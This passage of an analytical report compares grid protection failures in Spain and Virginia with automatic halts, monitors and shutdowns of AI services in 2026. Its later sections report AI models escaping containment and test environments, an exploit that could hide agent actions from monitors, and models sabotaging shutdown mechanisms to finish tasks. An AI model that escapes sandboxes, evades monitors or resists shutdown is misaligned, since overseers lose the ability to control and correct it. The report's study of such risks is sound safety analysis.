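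Its other recommendations on disconnection were to check the overvoltage limits and delays of generators and collector substations, to require small solar units to ride through high voltage, and to study the behaviour of units that operators cannot observe. It also recommended that renewable plants control voltage wherever possible, that reactors switch automatically, and that Spain keep its 400 kV grid below 420 kV. If every plant stays connected up to 440 kV, lowering the operating limit from 435 to 420 kV widens the margin before plants may trip from 5 to 20 kV.

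It is less clear whether operators have carried this out. Red Eléctrica was due to begin using the voltage control of renewable plants in the last quarter of 2025. By then Spain had repealed a set of "anti-blackout" rules, to the regret of UNEF, the solar industry association. In March 2026 Red Eléctrica said it had implemented many of the recommendations or was doing so, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). This is the operator's account of its own work, and it is weaker evidence about relay settings, which belong mostly to other companies. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

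Similar root causes had contributed to a disturbance in south-eastern Europe in 2024. On 18 May 2025, less than three weeks after the Iberian blackout, North Macedonia also had a blackout. ENTSO-E (2026) reported that another expert panel found operators had run the country's grid above its 420 kV limit. All the transformers between the 400 kV and 110 kV networks tripped, which left the lower-voltage network without its main supply.

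### Virginia, 10 July 2024

A data centre's thousands of servers need constant power, so an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) sits between them and the grid. The UPS is a set of batteries and electronics that takes over within milliseconds when the voltage dips. Diesel generators start if the problem lasts. When a whole building switches to backup power, the effect on the utility is the same as disconnecting a customer.

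On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia led to the unexpected loss of about 1,500 MW of load, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. The load was entirely data centres, at about 60 connection points on 25 to 30 substations, and individual losses ranged from 2 to 85 MW, according to *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025).

The line's protection had worked properly. Utilities reconnect a tripped line automatically because many short circuits, such as those from lightning, disappear once the current stops. If the fault is still there, each reconnection causes another voltage dip and the line trips again. Power Magazine reported six such faults, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds, in which the voltage fell to between 25 and 40% of normal.

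About 1,260 MW of the load disconnected at the third voltage dip. Many UPS units count dips and, after a preset number within a set period, switch the servers to backup power and keep them there. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*, which reprints part of the review, links the loss to the third automatic attempt to reconnect the line. Staff at many sites then had to switch back to grid power by hand, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*, so the load stayed off the grid for hours.

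The wind turbines in South Australia had a counter of the same kind in 2016, and the grid operator there did not know about it either. Repeated reconnection restores most lines quickly, and a counter protects a site from a supply that keeps failing, but together they turned one damaged line into a sudden surplus of 1,500 MW.

The grid coped easily with that amount. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and settled in four minutes. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks to bring it down. A similar event followed on 17 February 2025. PJM, the region's grid operator, put its size at about 1,500 MW, and NERC's chief engineer, Mark Lauby, put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

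### Virginia, 22 July 2026

The next event was more than twice as large. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion, the local utility. A conductor on a 230 kV line pulled out of its sleeve, apparently because loose or badly tightened bolts had overheated the joint.

| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line tripped, reconnected at once and tripped again |
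| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | Each end of the line reconnected and tripped again |
| 7:56:33 | 2,970 MW of data-centre load moved to backup power |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | Each end reconnected for the last time, tripped and stayed open |
| 7:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW moved to backup power |
| 7:57:40 to 7:58:14 | Three capacitor banks disconnected |
| 7:59:05 and 7:59:55 | Two shunt reactors connected |

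PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, somewhat less than the sum of the two waves, and the frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. The relays cleared every fault within two to three cycles (at most a twentieth of a second), and none tripped wrongly.

PJM thinks the data centres disconnected because of how their equipment responds to voltage disturbances. It also concluded that the second wave was a reaction to the high voltage caused by the first. If so, the event contained a small overvoltage loop like Spain's, with loads disconnecting instead of generators. However, the first wave began three seconds after an attempt to reconnect the line, and the second began ten seconds after the last attempt, so UPS controls that count voltage dips could also explain both waves. The preliminary findings do not establish which explanation is right. Dominion planned to finish a formal root-cause analysis of the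 line failure in September 2026.

The loop stopped after two waves, largely because of how the grid responded. Capacitor banks disconnected automatically on high voltage, operators connected reactors, and nearby generators with automatic voltage regulators absorbed more reactive power. Dominion gave examples of 266 Mvar from a plant close to the event and 150 Mvar from one farther away. Most of Spain's renewable plants could not respond this way because their reactive power depended only on their output.

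On a grid this large, frequency is less of a danger than voltage. The eastern grid's frequency rose by 0.092 Hz when 3,800 MW of load was lost, and at that ratio it would take a loss of over 40,000 MW to raise it by 1 Hz. Voltage, however, depends on local conditions, and the data centres are close together. The two main clusters in northern Virginia have had peak loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW, so a fault in the same place could disconnect much more load than it did in July.

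### Rules for data centres, and the owners' reasons

At the time of the July event, NERC's standards did not require data centres to stay connected, because NERC did not register them as users of the grid. Six days earlier, on 16 July 2026, FERC had ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards for computational loads by the end of the year. PJM reported that this first set will not include minimum requirements for riding through voltage or frequency disturbances, and that it expects those requirements in 2027.

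The first phase will cover connection requirements and the data that owners must give planners, including how their sites trip and recover. NERC's draft would register owners and operators of sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or above. This is a sensible first step, since in 2016 and 2024 grid operators did not know about the counters until hundreds of megawatts were lost. But collecting data won't correct bad settings, and new sites will keep connecting before the ride-through rule exists. David Souder, who runs system operations at PJM, argued that "you really need these requirements in place before the load comes on the system".

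A NERC working group published a draft of that later rule on 30 July 2026. The draft sets minimum requirements for riding through voltage disturbances and for resuming power use after a fault, and it lets regions set stricter ones. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had proposed its own ride-through requirements for large electronic loads in November 2025. PJM was considering changes to its rules in August 2026. In 2019 PJM had adopted voluntary guidelines for wind and solar inverters that had the same problem, which suggests that the industry could have anticipated it at data centres.

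Owners have good reasons to protect their servers from voltage dips. A typical server can run for about 20 milliseconds on the energy stored in its own power supply, so without a battery, a dip of 66 milliseconds to 25% of normal voltage would stop it. On a site of 85 MW, that could interrupt the work of thousands of customers at once. The batteries last only minutes, and diesel generators need time to start. An owner who has just seen three dips cannot know whether the fourth will be an outage of several hours, and starting the generators early costs little compared with losing power.

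This justifies using the battery during each dip, but it is a much weaker reason for staying off the grid for hours after the voltage has returned to normal. A site can run its servers on the battery for a tenth of a second and then draw from the grid again, so a ride-through rule need not expose the servers to the dip. But each return to the grid risks another transfer, batteries wear with use, and owners would need to keep enough charge for a real outage after several short dips.

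Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the data centres "are disconnecting too early". Like generator owners in 2003, data centre owners have an incentive to set tight limits, because others bear most of the harm from an unnecessary disconnection.

The timing and speed of the return also matter. In July 2026 the load came back within 30 minutes, after PJM had reduced generation to match the lower demand. If all 3,800 MW had returned in the same second, it would have caused a sudden shortage of that size, much as returning wind turbines disturbed the north-eastern part of the European grid in 2006. A site that returns within a second of the fault avoids this problem because the generators have barely changed their output. A site that has been off the grid for ten minutes should return gradually, on the grid operator's instruction.

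## Automatic halts in AI services as of late 2026

The data centres that disconnected from the Virginia grid were responding to limits in their own power equipment. The AI services that run in such buildings also have limits set in software. An automatic halt stops an AI service, or some of its functions, when a preset condition is met, without a person deciding at that moment. By early December 2026, these halts cut off single requests, connections and runs of AI agents (programs in which a model takes many steps by itself). People had ordered the longer pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that year.

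### What stops without a human decision

The most common halt ends a single request. A classifier, usually a smaller AI model, reads the request and the answer as the main model writes it, and scores how dangerous they are. If the score passes a limit, the service cuts the answer off. Anthropic added such classifiers in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4, to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In an earlier trial, classifiers of this kind raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

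Even a low error rate matters when an agent makes many requests in a row. If a classifier wrongly stops one harmless request in a thousand, a person who asks a single question will rarely be stopped. But an agent that needs 200 requests to finish a job has an 18% chance of at least one wrong stop (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), if the errors are independent. Whether the job fails then depends on how the agent's software handles a refusal.

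Suspending an account affects everything its owner has built on the service. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI has banned accounts with suspicious activity. Automated tools and human reviewers both take part in OpenAI's enforcement, so a suspension may or may not be automatic. OpenAI can also send a suspicious prompt to a safer model, so the customer keeps access to the service, but with less capability.

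Programmers borrowed the name "circuit breaker" for software that stops calls to a service that keeps failing. Suppose a shop's website sends 100 requests a second to an AI service that normally answers in half a second, so about 50 requests are open at a time. If the AI service stalls and the website waits ten seconds before giving up, 1,000 requests are open, which may exhaust the website's memory. A circuit breaker set to open after 20 failures stops new calls just after the first requests time out, and the backlog clears within another ten seconds. The shop's pages then load without the AI feature. After a preset wait, the breaker lets a test request through and closes again if the request succeeds.

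AI providers also refuse requests when a customer exceeds its quota or the provider's servers are full. This resembles load shedding, except that the customer's software often tries again straight away. If a request passes through three programs and each tries up to three times, one click can produce 27 attempts.

Halts of agents are newer. Anthropic built one after its Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, a classifier checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the models had been running without their usual cyber safeguards, another automatic limit, so that testers could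 measure their abilities.

OpenAI's August 2026 rules left the decision to halt an activity to staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. The system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after detection even if everyone followed the rules. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

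These monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning does not always reflect what drives a model's behaviour. OpenAI told Fortune that it designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

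### A shutdown that failed on 20 September

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but did not, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

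Protection engineers would call this a failure to trip, followed by slow backup. The backup was also slower than OpenAI's August rule allowed, unless staff had first judged the alert to be false. The failure shows that OpenAI had by then connected at least one alert directly to a shutdown. One publicised failure, without a count of successes, doesn't show how often that connection works.

### The pauses that people ordered

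OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work several times in 2026. Each was a decision by the company about its own research, testing or releases:

| Period in 2026 | Company | What stopped | How work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen |
| From July | OpenAI | Models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Staff cleared each workload separately |
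| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After two weeks, with stricter isolation and monitoring |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some training exercises | After several weeks, with new safeguards |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | After repairs and attempted escapes, with internet access barred |
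| November onwards | Anthropic | Initial training of the next large model | Planned for January 2027 at the earliest |

The July pause in staff access followed failures that OpenAI's tests before internal release had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The halt in the research clusters came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first restored a limited way to run code, then went through the other workloads one by one.

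When OpenAI announced the August pause on the 18th, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) was still on hold. Many workloads involving Astra, a model that might have critical hacking ability, also stayed on hold until they met the new security standard, and OpenAI moved safety research first. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that ordinary customers were hardly affected, since product work, most deployment and most research continued.

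Anthropic paused less. It said in mid-August that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But it had paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal tests. Dey, in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, adds that Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training exercises for problems and stopped some higher-risk ones for several weeks. Most had resumed by 31 August, while others were waiting for human review or further changes.

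OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after its September pause began, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The statement mentions only internal use, which suggests that customers had kept their access. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. It also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI did not resume training the model that had contacted the chatbot, and planned a new run instead.

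Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports a partial outside check by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

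Reports differ on what Anthropic's six-week delay, announced on 30 November, covers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to the release of a model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describes a delay to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. The second account is more likely to be right because it matches the dates given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which run from November to January. Johnson also quotes Amodei on two separate restrictions. Anthropic held back general releases until its misuse classifiers improved, and it limited staff use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

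Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay to pretraining. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research runs continued, so the delay sets the company back by somewhat less than six weeks. Amodei did not rule out a longer delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory in January.

None of the published accounts of these cases describes a halt of a public service that other companies relied on. The pauses made customers wait longer for new models, but they give little evidence about what would happen if a widely used model stopped without notice.

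### What laws and company rules require

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping its training and every copy under the developer's control. Large computing centres would have needed the ability to shut down the resources of customers who trained or ran such models.

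The bill also required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that it could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it set no threshold for that risk and no order of disconnection. It required each developer to describe the conditions for a shutdown in its own safety protocol, rather than setting them itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing mainly that it singled out the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

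California's replacement, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026 without the shutdown duty. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that control critical infrastructure. The people who oversee these systems must be able to interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". This requirement is relevant to the comparison with relays because it covers how a system stops as well as whether it can. The duty had not yet taken effect in late 2026, and a person triggers the halt. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but that is also a human decision.

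The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, asks companies to define in advance which risks they would accept, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, come closest to setting a trigger for a running service, because a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it. The rule applies only to that content and doesn't specify whether software or staff must discover it.

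Some company frameworks set a capability level that triggers a halt to development. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for halting further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" capability level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But people judge whether a model has reached that level and which safeguards are adequate. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might be at that level, and it kept running the training and evaluations that met its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to the public, and cites holding back another model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, as an example of pacing its releases.

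Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He proposed a federal law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. UA.News reports that his plan would let a regulator ban the release of a model that was too dangerous, and Johnson reports that he suggested a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted. OpenAI's leaders proposed adjustable limits on how far AI systems could exceed human intelligence. These proposals mostly concern models not yet released, so they would interrupt few existing services.

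The automatic triggers in use in 2026 thus came mainly from companies' own engineering, and each company set its own limits. No law described above requires a provider to check how its halts would affect another provider's.

### How many services share the same few suppliers

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic (40%), OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%) together received nearly 90% of what companies spent on access to language models. Menlo benefits if Anthropic's share looks large, and surveys of buyers are imprecise, but the combined share would be high even with a sizeable error. Cloud computing is somewhat less concentrated. Synergy Research Group put the combined world market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at a little over 60% in the same period.

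EU financial regulators have started to treat dependence on technology suppliers as a risk in its own right. Since January 2025, the law has required banks and insurers to assess this dependence. In November 2025 the authorities named 19 suppliers as critical for the sector, including the three large cloud companies.

Customers can protect themselves by using more than one provider. For instance, OpenRouter gives programmers access to many models through one connection, and can automatically send a request elsewhere if the first provider returns an error. This works well when one customer does it, but if many switch at once, the remaining providers need enough spare capacity.

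Suppose provider A handles 500 requests a second, B handles 300 and C handles 200, and each has 25% spare capacity. A then stops, and its customers' software diverts requests to B and C in proportion to their size:

| Share of A's requests that switch | Load on B (limit 375) | Load on C (limit 250) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 360 | 240 |
| 25% | 375 | 250 |
| 40% | 420 | 280 |

B and C can absorb up to a quarter of A's traffic. If more than that moves to them, their own customers start to get errors, and some of those customers' software may switch in turn. What happens next depends on whether B and C refuse the extra requests or let their servers fall behind on every request. Repeated attempts would lower the limit, and if every diverted request arrived twice, B and C could absorb only an eighth of A's traffic.

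### Outages that spread through shared systems

The best-documented failures of this kind happened inside cloud companies, which publish detailed accounts of them. According to Amazon's account of its outage on 19 and 20 October 2025, two copies of an automatic program were updating the internet address record for its DynamoDB database service in Virginia. One copy was running late and replaced the current record with an old one, which the other copy then deleted as out of date. This left the record empty, and the automation could not repair it. Engineers restored it by hand more than two and a half hours later.

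Much of the damage came after the database was back. Amazon's system for managing its physical servers depended on the database, and so many servers now needed attention at once that the management system kept falling further behind. Engineers had to limit new work before it recovered. Automatic health checks then began to remove working servers because newly started machines had not yet received their network settings. The checks put them back and removed them again, and the extra work slowed the checking system. In some cases the checks took a whole data-centre zone out of service for a customer.

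At 9:36 a.m. Pacific time, engineers switched off this automatic removal, and the healthy servers returned to service. Amazon later said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer (the equipment that spreads traffic over many servers) could remove this way. The failure also clearly affected at least one AI service. During the outage, the head of the AI search company Perplexity said publicly that Amazon's failure had caused Perplexity's.

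Microsoft described a similar spread of failures after a faulty configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, its network for delivering web traffic, on 29 October 2025. As failing machines dropped out of the pool, traffic became unbalanced across the healthy ones, which spread the problem to regions that were still partly working. Engineers brought machines back in stages to avoid overloading them.

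Failures can also pass from one company to another. On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud's system for checking permissions crashed worldwide after it received a policy with blank fields. Google's engineers stopped the crashes with a prepared switch that disabled the faulty code, but in one large region the restarting programs overloaded a database, and recovery there took much longer. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of websites, stored part of its data with an outside cloud provider, and its own services failed for almost two and a half hours. Cloudflare's report confirms this dependence but doesn't name the provider, though the timing points to Google.

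Google promised to change the permission system so that requests could still go through if a check could not be completed, which engineers call failing open. A system that fails closed blocks everything it cannot check. This is safer if the check guards against misuse, but it means that a fault in the checker causes an outage. The choice is harder for designers of a safety classifier for an AI service, because an attacker might deliberately crash a classifier that fails open.

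Cloudflare's largest outage of 2025 happened when its software exceeded a preset limit. On 18 November, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that the software uses to recognise automated traffic. The software accepted at most 200 entries from the file, far more than it normally needed, and crashed when the file exceeded that limit. Errors spread through the network from 11:20 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. ChatGPT and Claude were among the services that became hard to reach, although their models had not failed.

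Cloudflare's remedies included more switches for turning off single features across its whole network. On 5 December 2025, engineers used a switch of this kind to disable a rule in a security product. Nobody had applied it to a rule of that type before, and doing so triggered an old programming error that made servers fail on about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. The case matters for shutdown plans because a stop mechanism can have a hidden fault if engineers have not tested it on every kind of target.

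A safety-minded change also caused an outage at OpenAI on 11 December 2024. A new monitoring service overloaded the systems that control the company's computing clusters, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products were down for hours. Engineers identified the cause quickly but at first could not remove the monitoring service, because they needed the overloaded control systems to do so.

There is much weaker evidence that users diverted from one AI provider have overloaded another. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT failed for several hours, and Claude and Perplexity had trouble the same morning. Journalists suggested that people looking for a substitute had overwhelmed the other two services. This is plausible, since all three serve similar users, but it rests on timing, without traffic measurements. Timing is poor evidence because services can also fail together through a shared supplier, as ChatGPT and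 Claude did in the Cloudflare outage of November 2025. Minute-by-minute traffic figures could separate the two explanations, but companies rarely publish them.

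## How far the lessons of the grid apply to AI halts

Several researchers have compared networks of AI systems with power grids, mostly in a sentence or two, to explain how faults spread, but fewer have compared the protective stops themselves. There seems to be no published case of an automatic halt at one AI provider causing an outage at another, so we can use the history of the grid to decide what to look for but not to estimate how often such outages would happen.

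### Published comparisons

The fullest discussion is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), from the Cooperative AI Foundation. It lists blackouts among the failures that arise from the connections in a network. A system can work as intended and still contribute to serious harm across the network, so testing AI systems one at a time may miss the danger. The relay on the Sammis-Star line is a close example. The foundation also expects many AI agents to run on a few similar models, which would give them the same weaknesses. It recommends using a greater variety of models, monitoring for correlated behaviour and releasing updates gradually.

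The foundation suggests that regulators could require AI systems to pause their interactions when their behaviour passes certain thresholds. It gives the example of the crash of May 2010, when US stocks lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and trading stopped temporarily. It also warns that commitments triggered by a few agents could cascade through a network. That warning is about threats and promises between agents, but it probably applies to automatic halts too, because a halt is also a commitment to act on a preset condition.

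*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) compares the breakdown of cooperation among AI agents to grid cascades, in which load moves from failed equipment to the rest. *Looking Forward* (2025), on the reliability of AI agents, also draws on research into grid cascades, and recommends redundancy within and between the layers of an AI system to isolate faults. Both comparisons are about faults that spread, but in the 1965 and 2003 blackouts the grid's own protection systems did much of the spreading.

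In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes incidents in which an AI system works against its operators from accidental ones, in which many systems interact too fast for people to follow. For accidental incidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, which he compares to stock-market halts, emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors, and automatic disconnections under NERC's standards when grid frequency is abnormal. He argues that each of these separates tightly connected systems so that people can investigate and reset them. He thinks companies could install such breakers now with relatively little political difficulty, but he considers them generally unsuitable for ordering a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure because a false alarm would do too much harm.

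Experience with the grid supports only part of this argument. Load shedding at low frequency reduces the power shortage, but generators that disconnect at low frequency make it worse, as they did in Europe in 2006. Many of the rules written since 2003 therefore aim to keep equipment connected. The relays were also easier to put in place than binding rules on their settings, which came years later.

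In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) uses railways to show how one stop can affect others across a network. When a passenger pulls the alarm in one train, controllers have to deal with the trains behind it. He argues that a law on stopping AI should weigh both the risk of stopping too much and the risk of stopping too little.

The comparisons that follow are inferences from the blackouts and from published accounts of AI services, except where they name a source.

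### When one halt overloads the other providers

Suppose *N* equal providers each use a fraction *u* of their capacity. If one halts and all its work moves to the others, each of them has to carry

$$u' = u\,\frac{N}{N-1}$$

This exceeds their capacity if *u* is greater than (*N* − 1)/*N*. For three providers the limit is 67%. If several halt together, the margin is much smaller:

| Equal providers | Highest safe utilisation if one halts | Highest safe utilisation if two halt |
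|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | No provider left |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

The same rule applies to five equal lines, like those at Niagara in 1965. For unequal providers, the limit on utilisation is one minus the halted provider's share of total capacity. If capacity roughly follows the spending shares that Menlo Ventures estimated, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the only providers, a halt at Anthropic would overload the other two above 55% utilisation, and a halt at Google would do so only above 76%.

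If only a fraction *s* of the work moves and customers' software sends each diverted request *r* times, the limit becomes

$$u_{\text{limit}} = \frac{N-1}{N-1+sr}$$

With three providers, it rises to 83% if only 40% of the work moves, and falls to 40% if all of it moves and every request arrives three times. Retry settings in customers' software can therefore matter as much as the providers' spare capacity. The condition matters for a halt of a whole model or service, but hardly matters for the halts in common use in 2026, which stop one request or one agent and so move almost no work.

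### Limits that mistake heavy use for danger

An AI halt can mistake heavy use for danger, as the Sammis-Star relay did, if it acts on a number that grows with ordinary traffic. Suppose three services each receive a million requests an hour, and their classifiers flag 1,500 of those as possibly dangerous. Each service suspends its model if the hourly count of flagged requests passes a limit:

| Service | Limit | Flagged at first | After A stops | After B stops |
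|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 | 1,500, so it stops | | |
| B | 2,000 | 1,500 | 2,250, so it stops | |
| C | 2,500 | 1,500 | 2,250 | 4,500, so it stops |

The users sent 4,500 flagged requests an hour throughout, so the danger did not grow. If the limits had been shares of traffic (0.14%, 0.20% and 0.25%), only A would have stopped, because the flagged share stays at 0.15% wherever the users go. But an attacker can get around a limit based on share by hiding a thousand dangerous requests among enough harmless ones.

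Requests from defenders can also look like requests from attackers. After someone publishes a serious software flaw, security staff at thousands of companies may ask AI models about it within the same few hours. A classifier could flag these requests as a wave of attacks, and a halt would remove the service when defenders most needed it. Engineers reduced the equivalent problem in relays by adding a second measurement, the lag between voltage and current. For AI services, the second measurement might be the user's verified identity or a record of what an agent has done.

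Services from different companies can stop together if they share the same limit. The small generators that shared the 49.5 Hz limit in 2006 also belonged to many owners. A customer who pays for two assistants has no backup if both run on the same model and that model halts.

### Old settings, owners' incentives and restarts

Relay settings become outdated over years as the load on a line grows, but limits on AI systems could become outdated within months. Suppose an engineer sets a limit that halts any agent making more than 100 tool calls a minute, because the current model makes about 20. If the next model is faster and makes 120 a minute in normal use, the limit will halt healthy agents. A limit can also become too loose, because an alarm that gave people enough time to respond with a slow model may come too late with a fast one.

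The comparison with generator owners is less exact because they had a reason to set limits too tight. An AI provider loses revenue when it halts its service, and outsiders may bear much of the harm when it doesn't. Perez notes that whoever profits from continued operation may lack an incentive to interrupt it. AI providers could therefore set limits that are too loose. Fear of lawsuits or regulators would push them towards tighter limits, and customers who depend on the service would then bear much of the harm from halts.

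Restarts are difficult in both fields. If a service at utilisation *u* stops for *T* hours and every request waits, the backlog takes

$$T_{\text{clear}} = T\,\frac{u}{1-u}$$

to clear, because new requests keep arriving. After a one-hour stop this is two hours and 20 minutes at 70% utilisation, and nine hours at 90%. The provider can shorten it by discarding requests that nobody needs any more.

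An agent's unfinished work is harder to deal with. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and restarting it without checking whether the payment went through could lead it to pay twice. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, which operators have to shut down in a set order because an abrupt stop can cause the release they are trying to prevent.

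### Where AI services differ from a grid

An overloaded AI provider can refuse requests or make them wait. If three equal providers run at 80% of capacity and one stops, the other two each receive 120% of what they can handle. They can refuse one request in six and answer the rest. A power line cannot refuse current, and a grid can refuse customers only if someone has prepared to disconnect them. For AI providers, the overload condition is therefore the point at which they start to refuse work. The failure spreads further only if their servers crash, or if automatic checks remove servers that are merely slow, as happened at Amazon in October 2025. A complete collapse is therefore much less likely than on a grid, provided that the services refuse excess work early and customers' software does not keep resending refused requests.

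Software limits are also easier to correct. Germany needed years to retrofit its solar inverters, whereas an AI provider can change a limit on all its servers within minutes. But a faulty change spreads just as quickly, as happened in Cloudflare's outages. The provider cannot change retry limits in its customers' software, and those customers may not know what limits their own suppliers have set.

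Grid trips and AI halts differ most in purpose. Protection engineers try to disconnect as little as possible, but if the model itself is the danger, a halt may have to reach every copy, because any left running would still be dangerous. Perez argues that the developer, the company deploying an agent and the operator of the infrastructure can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it. NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'* adds that the developer may be unable to control copies on other people's hardware.

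Relay designers can assume that a transmission line will not interfere with its breaker, but an AI system might work against a halt. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. He cautions that such tests are stylised and do not show how often this would happen in real use. A model's output has effects only through the program that runs it, so operators can still stop the model by revoking that program's passwords or cutting its connections. Designers of an AI halt therefore have to put the controls where the model cannot change them.

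The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows how a halt can reach further than intended. According to Perez, the US government ordered the company on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages and was worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* criticizes the order for cutting off the UK without warning.

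People ordered this halt, so it is weak evidence about automatic triggers. It is also weak evidence about overload, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and few companies can have depended on it. But it shows the value of being able to stop part of a service. A substation with one breaker for all its lines likewise cannot disconnect just one of them.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, could make halts wider still. It would require developers of advanced models to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. If the department stopped several providers at once, the rest would need far more spare capacity than if only one had stopped.

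### The case for automatic triggers

Blackouts make unneeded trips look like the main danger, but the balance may differ for AI. Let *C* be the cost of an unneeded halt and *L* the cost of a missed one. A halt is worthwhile if the probability that the danger is real exceeds

$$p = \frac{C}{C+L}$$

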